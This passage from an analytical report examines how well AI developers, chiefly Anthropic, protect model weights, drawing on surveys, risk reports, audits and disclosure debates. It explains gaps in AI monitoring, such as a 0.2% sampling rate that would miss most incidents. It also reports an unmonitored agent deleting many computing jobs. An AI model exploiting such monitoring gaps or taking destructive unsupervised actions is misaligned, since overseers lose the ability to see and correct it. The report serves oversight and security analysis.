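DSIT surveyed whoever was most responsible for cyber security, who in a small firm is often the owner or chief executive. People describing their own work may exaggerate, and some don't know the answer. For example, 22% of businesses could not say whether they had insurance against cyber attacks.

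IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives more detail about AI but relies on a weaker sample. It summarises a study of 602 organisations that had all suffered a data breach. Only 40% used access controls on AI models and data. Fewer than half secured the identities of agents and other software, and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) puts that figure at 46%. 32% had finished an AI governance policy, and 38% had a strict approval process for deploying AI.

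ComplexDiscovery also reports that 29% regularly checked for AI tools that staff were using without permission, down from 34% a year earlier. The 29% may not be a share of the whole sample, because IBM (2025) gave the 34% as a share of organisations that already had an AI policy. If the 29% is also a share of those with a policy, about 9% of all the organisations ran such checks (0.29 × 0.32).

About 21% of the 602 organisations in IBM's sample, or 126, had an AI-related breach, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls on their AI. The 92% is hard to interpret alone because 60% of the whole sample also lacked these controls. Together, the figures imply that AI-related breaches affected about 4% of organisations with access controls (about 10 of 241) and 32% of those without (roughly 116 of 361).

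That large gap doesn't show that the controls prevented seven breaches in eight. Organisations that control access to AI probably have other good security practices too, and one that has just suffered a breach is more likely to call its controls inadequate. The two questions may also have used different definitions of access controls.

ComplexDiscovery also notes that the sample was not random, that the researchers thought it favoured organisations with mature security programmes, and that they did not test whether organisations that declined to take part were different. IBM sells identity and access products. Each year's study covers different organisations, so the fall in strict approval processes from 45% to 38% may not mean that any organisation dropped one.

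Neither survey's published results include a figure for human review of AI-generated code. The best evidence is still He and colleagues' study of one company, where people reviewed a shrinking share of changes.

### What developers claim about their weights

Anthropic publishes the most detail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's 186-page document, says Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-day flaws. Anthropic says no leading developer, itself included, can stop such states.

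Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. SL3 covers company insiders, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic's 2025 policy defined as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. These employees are the best placed to copy the weights, so a developer could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

The summary lists ten controls, including egress limits, two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys and an allowlist of programs that can run. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so readers can't tell whether, for instance, the two-person rule has exceptions.

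The other developers' 2025 frameworks are harder to compare because they describe different things.

| Developer | Attackers or level named | Approach to protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No RAND level | Layered defences, access management, supply chain security and outside audits |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Recommends SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | Stricter security for models that could speed up or automate AI research |
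| Meta (February 2025) | No RAND level | Access for a small team, and protection against theft as far as is feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI (August 2025) | A "motivated non-state actor" | Information security standards that xAI calls sufficient against that attacker |

Google DeepMind's levels are the easiest to interpret, but recommending SL4 for a future model doesn't show that the company has reached it. xAI makes a claim about its present security but gives little detail to support it. Meta's qualification would let it justify weaker security on grounds of cost.

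### Anthropic's security roadmap

When a company publishes dated goals, outsiders can later check whether it met them. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic writes that security depends on the weakest link, so the improvements it misses could matter more than those it completes. It also aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage.

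The roadmap also records delays. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of two experimental security projects, one of them a mock research environment with extreme security, from 15 May to 30 September. By October the company had run workloads in prototypes to measure how much these environments slowed people down, but had not concentrated on the physical security that such a site would need. It said in October that it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

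The other project checks that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live service and began digitally signing all internal token traffic, which has caught one harmless fault. This should make tampering with a model's output easier to detect, though a thief copying the weights file might never touch that traffic.

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met these goals. It judged that it had "broadly achieved" the first phase of both projects, and it marked its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" as complete after its automated system did better than human testers. Those tests covered filters against biological weapons, so they provide no evidence about the security of weights.

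### Outside estimates

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might be starting on SL4, while some were much further behind. She did not give levels for individual companies and said the estimate was her own. Her task force works with developers, so she probably knows more than most outsiders, but she also campaigns for stronger security.

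Her estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement about states and with RAND's 2024 conclusion that SL5 was out of reach. The three are not fully independent, since the task force uses RAND's scale and Anthropic staff contributed to the task force's draft standard. The estimate is also more than a year old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed thefts, but a theft can go unnoticed, so this doesn't establish what level developers have reached either.

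### What an audit can verify

Auditors can check whether a system is configured the way the company says it is, for example whether the weights are encrypted, whether one person can approve their own request, and whether former employees' accounts still work. They usually check a sample. If 2% of a developer's many servers are misconfigured, a sample of 25 has about a 40% chance of including one of them, and a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance. A sample drawn from the company's inventory can't include a forgotten server that isn't listed there.

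An auditor who examines records from several months can check whether staff followed a control, while a one-day visit can only confirm that the control exists. Tarnwick should ask the company it rents servers from for a report covering several months, and check which systems it covers and what exceptions the auditor found.

Access logs show who opened the weights only if the system recorded it. Anthropic disclosed a serious logging failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Its filters for biological weapons were off on platforms that outside contractors used. The setting that turned them off also stopped the logging of what they would have flagged, so an auditor reading the logs would have seen no warnings.

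Monitoring can have gaps even when it works as designed. According to the August summary, one monitor sampled just 0.2% of some internal traffic, and that was where the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating had happened. If the monitor picks each exchange independently, an incident spread over 100 exchanges has only an 18% chance of having even one examined:

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

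In another case, an agent that the monitoring did not cover deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, can prove that a route to the weights exists. If they fail, the developer learns only that these testers could not get in with the methods and time they were allowed. Commercial testers don't have a state's resources, so no audit can certify that a developer would stop a state. An audit that finds nothing wrong also can't prove that nobody has already copied the weights.

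Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that independent assessors evaluate its security and that it holds certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. A certificate shows that an accredited body found the required processes in place, but a company with good processes can still have its model weights stolen.

### Outside checking in late 2026

Outside reviewers have examined only parts of what Anthropic publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report's section on automated research, which is separate from the appendix on weight security. According to the August summary, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This test is better evidence than a document review because the tester could try to evade the monitoring.

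Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes the company's risk reports as subject to independent external review. But thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee the company had the right to request an external review of the August report and had not done so.

Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would get deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually have. They could widen the scope of checks, because they could ask why a server isn't on the agreed list of systems that an annual auditor sees. But they may become reluctant to criticise staff they have worked alongside for months. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on who should pay evaluators, what they should see and how to protect their independence. Until developers settle those points, readers can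 infer little from the commitment about how well anyone will check the weights.

The White House accord of September 2026 could bring outside audits to more companies. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The audits would be most useful if companies could not exclude weight storage from them or keep the main conclusions secret.

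Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require developers of general-purpose models to supply documents and information, including about security. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse or mislead it. Officials can use these requests to find out which attackers a developer plans for and whether its audits found problems. But the answers are the developer's own account, and confidentiality rules limit how much the public will learn from them.

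### Disclosure and its risks

The case for disclosure is that a company may miss its own mistakes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later raised that rating to low because it had overlooked the contractors' platforms. An outside tip had also alerted Anthropic to contractors misusing an access key on those platforms. Anyone could notice the correction because the original rating was public.

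Disclosure can also help attackers. Anthropic omitted the simple ways to disable its monitoring from the August report, partly to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. Good security should work even when attackers know its general design, but the omission was reasonable because a list of unfixed gaps is closer to a set of instructions.

The same tension appears in a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, which lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. One was whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, which it could answer publicly with little risk. Another was which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Congress has good reason to want that answer, but it would also be useful to spies.

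Developers can give sensitive details to a reviewer who is free to object to what they withhold from the public. Anthropic (2025) did this with an earlier risk report, giving METR the full text and asking whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic shares its unredacted roadmap with its board, its trust and all full-time employees, so many people could notice a false claim, although any of them could also leak it. Developers could publish which attackers they plan for, what share of their systems each control covers, who checked and when, and which deadlines they missed, because almost none of this would help a thief.
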